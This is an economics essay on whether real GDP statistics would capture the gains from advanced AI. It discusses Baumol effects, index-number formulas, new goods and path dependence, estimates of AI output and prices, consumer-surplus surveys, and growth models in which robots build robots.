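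The gain in this economy is small, however. Suppose the whole workforce could build 100 houses a year if it did nothing else. The economy begins with 50 houses and 50 units of code a year and ends with almost 100 of each, so people never become more than twice as well off, however good the programmers get. A chained index, like any other, records that whole doubling. Growth then falls toward zero because there is almost nothing left to gain.

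Coey gets the same zero growth when σ is above 0 but below 1, and here the gain can be much larger, because people can make use of extra code. If spending on the two goods is equal at the start, real GDP growth at time t is

g ÷ (1 + e^((1−σ)gt))

and living standards rise towards 2^(1/(1−σ)) times their original level. The next table assumes that output per programmer grows 10% a year, so that GDP growth starts at 5%.

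| σ | Total rise in living standards and real GDP | Years until growth drops below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2-fold | 29 |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 59 |
| 0.8 | 32-fold | 147 |
| 0.9 | 1,024-fold | 294 |

An economy with no growth can be a thousand times richer than it once was, but its real GDP will have risen a thousandfold along the way. Coey is right to warn against looking only at the latest growth rate, which misses this rise. Comparing GDP with its level before the change reveals it.

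Coey concedes in a footnote that, with homothetic preferences, growth added up over the years tracks living standards. GDP growth can miss a gain in living standards only if preferences are not homothetic, or if statisticians mismeasure quality and new products.

Coey also doubts that σ would stay the same. When houses or concerts become very expensive, inventing a good substitute can make someone a lot of money. Baumol acknowledged that the mass media had produced close substitutes for live performance. But better substitutes would raise GDP growth along with living standards, so they are a reason to expect faster growth rather than to distrust the GDP figures.

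### Prices from before and after the change

Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, begins by noting that US real GDP has risen only about sixfold since 1960. Yet Wentworth has a laptop, streamed music, noise-cancelling earbuds, a smartphone and an internet connection, and guesses that each would have cost at least a hundred times an average annual income in 1960, if anyone could have supplied it at all. By that reckoning, GDP should have grown by a factor of hundreds.

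Wentworth blames the choice of prices. In one example, people buy 3 units each of apples and brass at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents and people buy 15 units, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. Measured at the old prices, output triples, but at the new prices it rises only 36%. Since statisticians use recent prices, Wentworth argues, they give almost no weight to whatever has become cheap, and real GDP growth mostly measures growth in the goods that technology has revolutionised least.

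Wentworth therefore thinks that GDP's smooth growth through several technological revolutions is practically no evidence for or against a smooth arrival of advanced AI, though some people commonly argue that it supports one. GDP would look smooth even after a sudden jump in AI, because statisticians would calculate it at the prices that held after the jump, when at least some goods, such as paintings by the old masters, would still be expensive.

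That is true of an index with fixed late prices, but much less true of a chained one. In the apples-and-brass economy, the Fisher index more than doubles in the year of the discovery, and later price falls do not change that figure. Wentworth acknowledges BEA's switch to chaining but thinks the lesson for long-run growth is much the same, and supposes that most other countries still use fixed prices. A reader pointed out that nearly all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now use chaining.

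A sudden jump in productivity would show up in real GDP growth. Suppose that within one year AI cut the cost of half of everything people buy by 99%, and the workers this freed moved to the other half. Even if people kept buying all goods in fixed proportions, they could have 98% more of everything, and real GDP would rise by 98%. Growth would look smooth only afterwards, when the cheap half took about 1% of spending and further progress in it added little to GDP growth. Wentworth accepts something close to this, noting that dramatic growth in one sector raises chained GDP growth for a few years, until that sector's prices have fallen far enough.

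Wentworth's argument works better as an account of how widely progress has spread. From about the 1830s to the 1960s, nearly every major industry advanced quickly. Even house-building gained light timber frames, standard sizes of lumber, plywood and indoor plumbing. In recent decades progress has mostly been in information technology, while builders still use methods from the second half of the 20th century. GDP growth has slowed, as expected of a measure that depends heavily on the sectors that have progressed less. By the same reasoning, slow GDP growth alongside spectacular AI would be good evidence that AI had not yet done much for most of what people spend money on.

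In an update to the post, Wentworth agrees that GDP at 1960 prices would be no better a measure of well-being, but still prefers early prices for judging how "crazy" the future would look to people today. After all, GDP at 1960 prices indicates how strange the present would look to someone from 1960.

Trammell disagrees in a comment under his own post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025). Suppose caviar becomes very cheap to make and someone builds a car that runs on it. If caviar costs $1,000 a kilogram today and each driver burns 500 kilograms a year, every driver adds $500,000 a year to GDP at today's prices. The world would look much as it does now, except that cars would run on caviar.

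The physicist Jess Riedel uses transistors to make the same objection in that discussion. A transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and manufacturers now produce almost 10²¹ of them a year. At the 1949 price, a year's output would be worth nearly $10²⁴, roughly ten billion times world GDP. This is an extreme form of the substitution bias that made BEA give up fixed prices.

Trammell suggests that chained GDP might suit Wentworth's purpose better. If people pay attention to goods roughly in proportion to what they spend on them, share-weighted growth could be a reasonable index of how fast the world seems to be changing.

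### New goods that lower growth

Trammell's own argument is that an invention can make people better off while lowering GDP growth, if output of the new product grows more slowly than output of the old ones. This argument does not depend on whether statisticians use early or late prices.

His 2025 post proves that this is possible with an economy of two goods. The population is constant, people consume everything at once, and each person's utility is

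u = ln x₁ + x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the goods. An extra unit of good 2 is always worth 1. An extra unit of good 1 is worth 1 ÷ x₁, so its value drops as people get more of it. At first only good 1 exists. Its output grows 2% a year, and so does GDP.

When x₁ reaches 1, a technological advance automates all production and also makes good 2 possible. Productivity in both goods then grows 30% a year for 14 years, compounded continuously, which makes the economy e^(0.3 × 14) ≈ 67 times as productive. The two goods cost the same, and beyond 1 unit, good 1 is worth less to people than good 2, so they keep buying 1 unit of good 1 and spend the rest of their income on good 2. GDP grows 30% a year, and by year 14 each person has 1 unit of good 1 and 66 units of good 2.

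Productivity in good 2 then stops growing, while productivity in good 1 grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, so each year's output of good 1 is 2.7 times the previous year's. Whenever the quantity of good 1 doubles, its price halves, so it keeps the same 1/67 of spending. GDP growth is therefore 100% ÷ 67, or 1.5% a year, which is lower than before automation.

If nobody had invented good 2, GDP would have grown 30% a year for 14 years and 100% a year after that. Ten years into the last phase, real GDP would be about 1.5 million times its level at the moment of automation, compared with less than 80 times that level with good 2. Yet people are better off with good 2. Without it, they would have 67 times as much of good 1 but nothing else, and they would gladly trade most of it for good 2.

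Each growth rate is correct for its own economy. With good 2 available, a year's progress in good 1 is worth as much to people as one more unit of good 2. They already have the equivalent of 67 units, so the gain is 1.5%. In the economy without good 2, the same progress multiplies everything people have. Utility rises by the same amount each year in both economies, but GDP growth is 67 times higher in the poorer one because it expresses each gain as a proportion of what people already have. So the proof that GDP growth measures small gains correctly doesn't help us decide which of two possible economies is better off.

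Trammell chose preferences that make the contrast extreme. People without good 2 would need more than 10²⁶ times as much of good 1 to compensate, and progress in good 2 stops just when almost all spending goes to it. Milder assumptions would produce a smaller gap.

Good 2 also arrives at exactly the price at which people start to want it, so its introduction creates no unmeasured gain. The example therefore differs from the usual complaint about new goods, which is that they often arrive at prices well below what some buyers would have paid, and the statistics don't count those buyers' gain.

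If productivity in good 1 grew faster and faster, GDP growth in this economy would rise too, though it would always be a small fraction of what it would have been without good 2. But if people can get only a limited amount of utility from good 1, GDP growth falls to zero however fast output of good 1 accelerates. Trammell guesses that utility from today's goods is limited in this way, and that new goods have raised the limit many times before.

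### String quartets and path dependence

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) base their case on the limit to how much people can gain from more of the same goods. Jones also expects infinite software to make people only 2% richer. They observe that infinitely many apples in one day would not give anyone infinite utility, and that Nathan Rothschild died of an infection in 1836 despite an enormous fortune. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, adds that George Washington could not have bought antibiotics or an air conditioner even by selling his estate. If existing goods can give people only so much, lasting progress has to come from new or better ones.

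Their example begins with an economy that produces only food. People then invent string quartets. Total utility is the sum of the utility from each good, which is

u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1−θ) ÷ (1 − θ), with θ above 1

Here c is the quantity consumed, ū is the most utility the good can provide, and c̄ is a constant that makes utility zero when c is zero. Food output grows 5% a year and quartet output grows 1%. Because food becomes plentiful faster, its marginal utility falls faster, and people shift their spending to quartets. GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1% as quartets come to take nearly all spending.

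In Trammell's version of the example, people have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and they have music as well. Yet real GDP falls further and further behind what it would have been without quartets. Suppose θ is 2, both goods are already plentiful, and people spend equal amounts on each. Real GDP then rises about 5-fold over the next century, compared with 148-fold without quartets.

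Trammell then removes the quartets. This can only lower real GDP further, even though the economy ends up with the same goods it would have had if nobody had invented them. An example shows how large this path dependence can be. Suppose θ is 2 and ū is 1 for both goods, so that u(c) = c ÷ (1 + c), and statisticians update the weights continuously.

| | Food | Quartets | Quartets' share of spending | Real GDP | Utility |
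|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100 | 0.5 |
| People add quartets | 1 | 1 | 50% | 348 | 1.0 |
| Food output grows | 9 | 1 | 74% | 861 | 1.4 |
| Quartets disappear | 9 | 0 | 0% | 95 | 0.9 |
| Food grows and nobody ever invents quartets | 9 | 0 | 0% | 900 | 0.9 |

Two groups of people both end with 9 units of food and nothing else, but real GDP is 95 for the group that once had quartets and 900 for the group that never did. The first group's GDP is lower than it was at the start, when they had a ninth as much food. Quartets took a smaller share of spending when they arrived, while food was scarce, than when they disappeared, so losing them lowered the index by more than gaining them had raised it.

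Some economists would reply that GDP is meant to measure production, not welfare. Trammell and Jones don't think this helps, and the table supports them, because the economy produces exactly the same things in the last two rows.

These results depend on non-homothetic preferences. With homothetic preferences, real growth equals the growth of a utility index, so it cannot depend on the route. The preferences in the table are clearly non-homothetic. A person would rather have 1 unit of food and no quartets (utility 0.5) than a tenth of a unit of each (0.18). If both options are 100 times larger, the person prefers having both goods, because 10 units of each give 1.82 and 100 units of food give only 0.99. Trammell and Jones say that real preferences are non-homothetic too, which is hard to deny, since poor people spend a larger share of their income on food than rich people do.

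Useful products seldom disappear once invented, so statisticians are unlikely to encounter the case in the table's fourth row. It matters in theory because, if the same goods can give a real GDP of either 95 or 900, the index does not measure an underlying amount of output. Trammell told the research organisation Epoch AI in a 2025 interview that real GDP "is not a quantity". He asked listeners to imagine a second United States that is identical to the real one in 1950 and in 2025, but where events happen in a different order in between, with the iPhone arriving in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Unless everyone has the same, unchanging, homothetic preferences, any total growth figure could result from some such history, even with perfect measurement.

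Differences between people can produce the same effect. In the interview, Trammell imagined two groups with different tastes who take turns being rich. If output of each group's favourite goods grows while that group is rich, those goods have a large weight at the time and measured growth is high. If it grows while the other group is rich, measured growth is low.

### Comparing countries, decades and possible futures

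Real GDP nevertheless goes along with prosperity in most comparisons. Countries with a high GDP are nearly always better places to live than countries with a low one, and later decades are nearly always better to live in than earlier ones. Trammell accepts this but argues that it does not show that GDP would be higher in the better of two possible futures.

To explain why, he imagines a long list of goods that people could invent in order. Food output grows 5% a year, string quartet output half as fast, haircut output a third as fast, and so on. If people invent the first n goods, GDP growth eventually settles at (5/n)% a year, which is 5% with one good and 0.5% with ten. Each invention makes people better off but GDP lower than it would have been, so GDP and prosperity are perfectly anticorrelated across possible futures.

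Higher GDP still goes with greater prosperity in this economy. At any moment every country can choose from the same list of goods, so a country with a higher GDP can afford more of them. If bad harvests or recessions cut all output by 10% every other year or so, people are better off in the years when GDP is higher. Over a century, GDP rises because output of the existing goods grows, and prosperity rises both because of that growth and because people have new goods. None of these comparisons is between two different lists of inventions at the same date, so none could reveal the problem.

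Trammell imagines a phone call from 2046 that reveals which of two random futures has happened. He thinks people should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth. He doesn't assign probabilities to the futures because he doubts that people could agree on any. His claim that GDP growth is only weakly correlated with how well off people are therefore rests on his own judgement of which futures are likely.

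The argument depends largely on whether output of later inventions grows more slowly than output of earlier ones. Trammell admits that it often does not. Output of semiconductors, for example, has grown far faster than output of musical performances, which are much older. But he gives two reasons why a future with more new goods might have slower growth.

One reason GDP growth can slow is that research has to cover more products. If a fixed number of researchers can raise productivity in a single good by 5% a year, and their work on one good does not help with others, then spreading them over n goods raises productivity in each by 5/n% a year. Some growth models use this mechanism to explain why growth has not accelerated despite a large increase in the number of researchers. These models usually treat goods as close substitutes, which would make the extra variety wasteful. Trammell points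 out that growth would slow in the same way if people valued the variety highly. The assumption that research on one good does not help with others is weak for AI, since a general-purpose technology can improve many products at once.

His other reason is that producers learn by doing and make new goods in small quantities while these are still expensive, so they might find it harder to expand output of a new good than of one past the prototype stage. This is less convincing, because on a standard learning curve costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and it doubles fastest when it is small. Many new products would then grow faster than old ones, and would raise GDP growth as soon as people spent much on them.

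### Whether this is only the Baumol effect

On 12 February 2025, Riedel questioned whether Trammell's two-good example had much to do with new goods or automation. In Riedel's version, good 2 is available from the beginning, but people buy none of it until productivity passes a certain level. GDP growth then falls from the rate of progress in good 1 towards the slower rate in good 2, for example from 2% towards 0.5%, without any invention. If automation doubled both rates, growth would still end up at 1%.

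On this view, the shape of people's preferences causes the slowdown, and the example is an ordinary case of the Baumol effect. Riedel concluded that the past is a reasonable guide. A shift in what people want could slow growth at any time, and there is no particular reason to expect it when AI arrives.

Trammell was happy to call the mechanism a Baumol effect, but he thought people had overlooked that it can operate after full automation. Those who cite Baumol against forecasts of rapid growth usually have in mind goods that only people can make, and their opponents reply that such goods are scarce or easy to replace. In Trammell's example, machines can make everything, but growth is still slow.

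He also disagreed about timing. The advances that automate today's production would presumably make new products possible too, which gives a reason to expect what people buy to change at the same time. At 30% growth a year, an economy soon becomes several orders of magnitude larger, so the change in spending would only have to occur at some point during that growth, not at the income people have now.

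Riedel asked in reply what product would be impossible without full automation, even in an economy with unlimited time to grow. Riedel could think of only one candidate, and it was contrived: paintings by human artists of an otherwise fully automated economy. If people could in principle already make a good, it is just too expensive for now, and their existing preferences determine how much they will eventually spend on it. Trammell changed the title of his post to mention new goods, and said he had set out to show that the effect was possible, not that it was likely.

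Riedel seems right about the mechanism, because a good that nobody has invented has the same effect on GDP as one that nobody can afford. Trammell has the better argument about timing. Past spending is a poor guide to what people would want if they were a thousand times richer, and AI that made them that rich would make those untested preferences matter within decades. But neither point settles whether GDP growth would rise or fall, because people could then turn to goods whose output is growing quickly.

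Riedel expects rapid GDP growth as long as some people have unlimited wants, such as for computers the size of Jupiter or voyages to the Andromeda galaxy. Trammell said he would be surprised if the effect of new goods alone outweighed the boost from automation, and thought new goods might just as well add to that boost.

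## The case that official statistics miss AI output

Other economists accept the concept of real GDP, which Trammell disputes, but doubt the data used to calculate it. The price indexes, the product categories and the rules for what GDP includes all predate AI, so official growth could be slow even while output is rising faster.

Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), who all work at BEA, explain in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that the agency tracks thousands of products, with separate categories for three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but none for AI alone. Government agencies do not collect prices specifically for AI products either. BEA could build a satellite account, a supplementary set of figures for one slice of the economy, as it has for outdoor recreation. The account would probably have to rely on private data, because new government surveys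 would take many years.

### An estimate of US AI output

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate the output of US AI from the electricity it uses. For a given mix of chips, the amount of computing rises in proportion to power consumption. They convert projected electricity use into hours of use for each type of chip, then multiply those hours by the lowest rental price they could find for that type. They estimate that US AI computing was worth $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growing about 144% a year. The physical amount of computing roughly tripled each year.

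They then assume that half the computing goes to inference (running finished models for users) and half to training and research. They base this split on anecdotal accounts because there are hardly any data on it.

To deflate spending on inference, they track the price of the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token, a fragment of a word, falls 97% a year, or 35-fold. But models' answers to benchmark questions become about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price per answer falls 94%, or 16-fold. Spending on inference grew 2.45-fold in 2024, and multiplying that by 16 gives a 39-fold rise in real output.

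The training calculation uses an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about two thirds a year. The physical amount of computing also tripled, so real training output grew almost ninefold.

Korinek and McKelvey report combined growth of 2,290% for 2024. This is a Laspeyres figure because it averages the two growth rates using equal spending weights. The Fisher formula would give about 1,750%.

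They also calculate an "AI GDP" by imagining that all AI activity takes place on an island that imports electricity and labour. In 2025 the island produced $110 billion of training, which they count as investment in models, and $164 billion of AI services, which they value at 1.5 times the cost of computing. Subtracting $12 billion for power and $11 billion for labour leaves about $250 billion. AI GDP grew about 145% a year in nominal terms and about 2,600% a year after quality adjustment.

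At that rate, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, about as much as the whole US economy produced. The comparison is meaningless, for the same reason BEA tells users to calculate shares from current-dollar figures. In current dollars, AI GDP was about 0.8% of US GDP.

The $164 billion for services is also an estimate, not a count of sales. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) puts worldwide revenue from AI applications, models, tools and cloud computing at $72 billion in 2025. The $164 billion estimate is higher partly because it is based on computing and so includes the free use that AI companies provide.

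### Why a wrong AI price may leave GDP unchanged

Most AI is an intermediate input, which one business buys from another to make its own product. GDP counts only final output, so an error in the price of an intermediate input can cancel out in the total.

Suppose that law firms are the only buyers of AI and households are the only buyers of legal services. In year 1, law firms buy $20 of AI and sell $100 of legal services. In year 2, they spend $20 on AI again, but its price has halved. Households buy 4% more legal services at an unchanged price. The next table values everything at year 1 prices and compares the results when statisticians miss the fall in AI's price and when they record it.

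| | Year 1 | Year 2, AI price fall missed | Year 2, AI price fall recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sold to law firms | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Legal services sold to households | $100 | $104 | $104 |
| Value added by law firms | $80 | $84 | $64 |
| Real GDP | $100 | $104 | $104 |

The error changes which industry appears to grow. If statisticians miss the fall in AI prices, AI output appears flat while value added in law firms grows 5%. If they record it, AI output doubles and value added in law firms falls 20%, because the firms used twice as much AI to serve households only slightly better. Real GDP grows 4% either way, since the extra AI is added as the AI industry's output and subtracted as the law firms' input.

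An error in the price index for legal services would not cancel out. If AI also made each contract 5% better and the index missed this, true output would be $109.20, and true growth would be 9.2%, not the measured 4%. Accurate GDP figures therefore depend less on the AI price index than on the price indexes for what households, governments, investors and foreigners buy.

Bontadini and colleagues sort AI products along these lines. Households and governments buy some AI applications directly. Other businesses make up almost all the buyers of access to the underlying models, tools for building with them and AI cloud computing. When a company rents AI capacity for its current work, the accounts credit the income from that capacity to the provider rather than the user, but total value added stays roughly the same.

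Investment is an exception because it counts as final output. A company that rents computing to build its own specialised model is investing, since the model will last for years. But the accounts may record the bill as a current cost, which makes GDP too low. When the accounts do recognise AI assets, agencies often value them at the sum of their costs and apply general software price indexes, according to Brookings' *Counting AI*.

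### How much growth could be missing

If all the quality improvements that Korinek and McKelvey measure had passed directly into final output, US growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They present this as an upper bound, because nobody knows how much final output businesses get from each extra unit of AI.

The bound also depends heavily on the index formula. AI GDP was about 0.15% of US GDP in 2023, 0.35% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. Combining these shares with Korinek and McKelvey's real growth rates in an annual Fisher index gives contributions of 2.1 percentage points in 2024 and 5.0 in 2025, near their figures after allowing for the growth already in official statistics. A Törnqvist index gives only 0.8 and 1.9 points. The formulas diverge because AI output grows 27-fold in a year. The lower figures are closer to what an index with continuously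 updated weights would give.

Four percent of US GDP is about $1.2 trillion, nearly five times the value of AI GDP in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey estimate $68 billion for AI services in 2024. If the same services cost 94% less in 2025, buyers could have saved about $64 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. The rest of the $1.2 trillion would have to come from extra uses of AI that buyers had not thought worth paying for at the 2024 price.

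Conversable Economist similarly objects that this kind of quality adjustment tracks what AI companies produce, while buyers may care much less about extra speed and power beyond some point. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain, and add that people often use needlessly powerful models for simple tasks.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

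The 94% figure is at the high end of the available estimates. The lowest estimates come from the matched-model method, commonly used by statistical agencies, which tracks the price of each existing product from month to month. If a new model is twice as capable as an old one but sells at the same price, and the old one's price doesn't change, a matched-model index shows no change.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compares this method with a hedonic index. Zhu combines scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability, θ, and fits the equation

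log price = α + βθ + δₜ

where β is how much more buyers pay for capability and δₜ is the effect of month t. Changes in δₜ then give the change in price at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026 the matched-model index fell 7% a year and the hedonic index fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average listed price actually rose, so the whole fall came from better models entering the market.

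This estimate is fragile too. An August 2026 version of the paper gave a price decline of about 52% a year, but the prices for its final month came from a different source, and Zhu dropped that month in November. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones may also have leaked into training data. Removing them hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it can cut the estimated rate of price decline by more than half, because the index depends on the size of the gaps between models as well as their order.

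The OECD's figures are somewhat higher. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, report that the OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell 80% on average in two years. In the OECD's 2026 update, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the index for language models falls nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Prices fall even faster in studies of the cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find that this price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for frontier models.

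The last column of the next table shows what each index would imply for real output if spending on AI services grew 145% a year.

| Price index | Fall per year | Implied real growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | 7% | 160% |
| Zhu, hedonic | 40% | 310% |
| OECD, language models, 2024–26 | 51% | 400% |
| André and colleagues, all model types, 2023–25 | 58% | 490% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 80–90% | 1,100–2,400% |
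| Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | 3,800% |

Some of the spread arises because the indexes cover different periods and models. They also differ in method. Zhu averages over all the models on sale, while Korinek and McKelvey in effect assume that buyers switch to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Many buyers don't, so the 94% figure probably overstates how fast prices fell for the typical user. AI output grew very fast by any of these measures, but nobody can yet say whether it grew fourfold or fortyfold in a year.

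Most of these indexes also measure the price per token, but buyers want finished tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives an example in which the cost per task fell. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million with a newer model that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold. But the OECD warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so the effective cost of using AI could rise. Zhu's data are not enough to determine whether the price of a completed task rose or fell.

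### Errors in final output

Errors in the price index for US consumer software affect GDP because households are the final buyers. The official index fell about 5% a year for 25 years, then rose at an annual rate of 73% between November 2025 and March 2026. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, argue that a quarter to well over half of the category's contribution to inflation may be measurement error.

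BEA takes the index from a consumer price index category that includes flash drives and blank discs, but uses it to deflate spending that does not include them. Flash drives had become about 70% more expensive, largely because AI data centres were buying so much memory. Removing these products reduces the index's rise from 73% to 52%.

The index also has no explicit quality adjustment, so a subscription that costs more because it now includes an AI assistant counts as a price rise. Barbarino and colleagues found that leading AI models improved by an average of 39% on benchmarks over the four months. If a quarter of that improvement reached consumer software, the quality-adjusted price rise is 22%, and if half did, it is 1%. They have no direct evidence of what fraction reached it.

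With the 22% figure, software's contribution to annualised inflation in consumer spending other than food and energy falls from 0.66 to 0.24 percentage points. Such spending is roughly 60% of GDP, so official figures would have understated annualised real GDP growth by about a quarter of a point for four months, or less than a tenth of a point over a full year. The problem may be growing, though. The Richmond Fed's *AI imprint on prices and inflation* shows software prices up 14.5% in the year to May 2026, the largest rise since the series began in 1977.

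Public services may be a larger problem. Statisticians often value them at what they cost to provide, because governments rarely sell them. If AI let a welfare office handle the same cases just as well with a fifth less spending on staff and supplies, the office's measured output could fall by a fifth even though its actual output had not changed. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) expect AI's contribution to education, welfare administration and policing to go largely unrecorded for this reason. They see a related problem in health care, where a more accurate diagnosis may not change costs or revenue.

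### Free services and GDP-B

Many people use AI for free. Coyle and Poquiz cite May 2025 figures in which OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users. A free service has no price, so it gets no weight in household consumption, however useful it is.

GDP-B is an attempt to measure such benefits. Researchers ask people how much money they would accept to give up a product for a month. Someone who gives up a product also stops paying for it, so the answer should equal the consumer surplus, the difference between what the product is worth to that person and what it costs.

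Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked representative samples of US adults this question about all AI chatbots. The average answer rose from $98 a month in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, and the number of adult users rose from 98 million to 115 million. Multiplying these figures gives an annual surplus of $116 billion in July 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page on the project lists a surplus of $183 billion in July 2026.

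Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate that put the consumer surplus at $97 billion in 2024, compared with only about $7 billion in US revenue from generative AI at four leading companies.

A small number of enthusiasts account for much of the total. The median answer was $3.40 in July 2025 and $11.40 in March 2026. If every user had given the median answer, the surplus would have been $4 billion and then $16 billion. The average is the right figure for calculating a total, but its accuracy depends on whether people who name very large sums mean them.

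Even at face value, these figures would not greatly change measured growth. The surplus rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, or about 0.2% of US GDP. One also cannot simply add it to GDP, because nearly every product gives its buyers some surplus that GDP leaves out. People would want compensation for giving up coffee or electricity too. GDP-B does show how AI can make people better off when no money changes hands. The disagreement is partly about what GDP should include, not just how well statisticians measure it.

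Free AI can even lower measured output. If people ask a chatbot a legal question they would once have paid a lawyer to answer, recorded spending on legal services falls, although the people asking are no worse off. Coyle and Poquiz cite Hulten and Nakamura, who call this "output-saving technical change". Coyle and Poquiz expect it to matter most in the short run, since people will eventually spend the money they save on something else.

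### The new accounting standard

The 2025 System of National Accounts deals with some of these problems. It makes AI a distinct type of software, so countries that adopt it should eventually publish separate figures for AI investment. It also treats data as an asset. According to Bontadini and colleagues, a company with a long-term contract for dedicated cloud hardware should now record an investment if it bears the risk of operating the equipment. A software licence of a year or more also counts as investment, even if the software runs in the cloud. But the new rules do not extend this to pay-per-use access to AI models, which is how most businesses buy AI.

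The standard recommends valuing data at the total cost of producing it. Coyle and Poquiz point out that training data becomes more valuable as the models trained on it improve, whatever the data cost to collect. Cost is also a poor guide to the value of AI-generated work. A company might use an advertising jingle for years, which would normally make it an asset, but if AI wrote it for almost nothing, valuing it at cost would put its value close to zero.

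Coyle and Poquiz want statistical agencies to begin by recording which AI services businesses buy and how much they spend, since current surveys mostly ask only whether a business uses AI. They also propose adding questions about individual tasks to labour force surveys, collecting more data on how people spend their time, and using customer ratings and benchmarks to adjust for the quality of services. They want to go beyond spending because AI may change how work gets done without changing what a business buys. Had statisticians recorded purchases between industries during the Industrial Revolution, they would have seen more steam engines and cotton but missed the factory system, which a count of factories and urban textile workers would have revealed.

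Of these proposals, better price indexes and records of AI investment would change the official growth rate. Data on time use would be useful evidence alongside GDP, but would not be included in it under the present rules.

### The earlier debate about mismeasurement

When productivity growth slowed in the 2000s, some economists argued that GDP was missing a technological boom because the statistics failed to capture the internet and free digital services. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) and Syverson (2017) examined this explanation. As Korinek and McKelvey report, they concluded that the mismeasurement was real but too small to account for the slowdown, and that it did not match the pattern of the slowdown across countries. Measurement errors could explain a slowdown only if they had grown, and there were already errors before it, since official price indexes had long understated how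 fast semiconductors were getting cheaper.

Korinek and McKelvey think GDP accurately shows that AI has so far improved people's lives only modestly, and they do not claim that errors in measuring AI are large enough today to move headline GDP much. They are concerned about the future, and in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), a policy brief based on the same research, they urge agencies to start building satellite accounts for AI now.

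They think AI could differ from computers and the internet because it can substitute for labour. Those technologies made people more productive, but people still had to use them, which limited both the gains and how much statisticians could miss. If AI can do the work itself, that limit weakens, first in office work and later, with better robots, in physical work.

The argument shows that the gains could be much larger, but not that GDP would miss them. If AI could draft contracts without lawyers, competition should push down the price of legal services, and the ordinary price index for legal services would record the fall even if no one measured AI. Korinek and McKelvey themselves expect that, as AI starts to compete with human workers, its price may fall more slowly and its growth may begin to appear in GDP, perhaps abruptly. GDP would most easily miss large gains in health care, education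 and government, where AI might greatly improve services whose output statisticians still infer from their cost.

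## The case that full automation would show up in GDP

Most arguments that GDP growth would be slow depend on something staying scarce, such as nursing, housing or a newly invented good. If machines could make everything, including more machines, they could also produce more of whatever was scarce. The choice of weights in real GDP would then matter much less, and growth could become fast enough to be obvious in GDP.

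### Robots that build robots

Trammell doubts that GDP measures prosperity, but he finds this argument powerful. Suppose robots do all the work. There are K of them, and in a year each can build A new robots or make other goods of the same value. Output, measured in robots, is AK. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output in new robots, and a fraction d of the existing ones wear out each year, the number of robots grows at the rate

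sA − d

Output grows at the same rate even if nobody invents anything. Today's economy can't grow this way because investment adds machines but not workers, so each extra machine has fewer people to run it. The next table assumes that the economy invests 20% of its output and that 10% of robots wear out each year.

| Robots that one robot can build in a year (A) | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
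| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 250,000 | about 5,000,000% |

The last row is based on octopuses, some of which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. Trammell treats this as a low estimate of what robots could eventually do, because each octopus egg has to build a whole animal by itself, while robots could divide the work along a specialised supply chain. If engineers keep improving the robots, A rises and growth accelerates until it reaches whatever limit physics and natural resources set.

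The index problem can disappear in such an economy. Suppose the robots are interchangeable, and a haircut always takes twice as much robot time as a loaf of bread. Relative prices then never change, so the Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher indexes all give the same growth rate. People can shift their spending from bread to haircuts without slowing real GDP growth, because robots can move from baking to cutting hair.

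If robots improve faster at some jobs than at others, relative prices do change. Total spending then grows with the number of robots, if each robot's earnings stay constant, while the price of each good falls as robots get better at making it. Subtracting the price changes from the growth in spending gives

real GDP growth = growth in the number of robots + Σ sᵢaᵢ

where sᵢ is the expenditure share of good i and aᵢ is the growth in robots' productivity at making it. Only the second term depends on what people buy. If the number of robots grows 30% a year and they get no worse at anything, real GDP grows at least 30% a year.

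Trammell says the argument relies on homothetic preferences. It does not need them if robots are fully interchangeable, but he also notes that preferences matter if different machines make different goods and people shift their spending towards goods whose machines multiply slowly.

### A thousand years in ten

Trammell's second argument is about speed. If robots could do everything people do, but 100 times faster, they could fit the next thousand years of discoveries, products and social changes into ten. If the economy would otherwise have grown 2% a year over that time, it would now grow by a century's worth every year, multiplying real GDP by about 7.2 annually (1.02¹⁰⁰).

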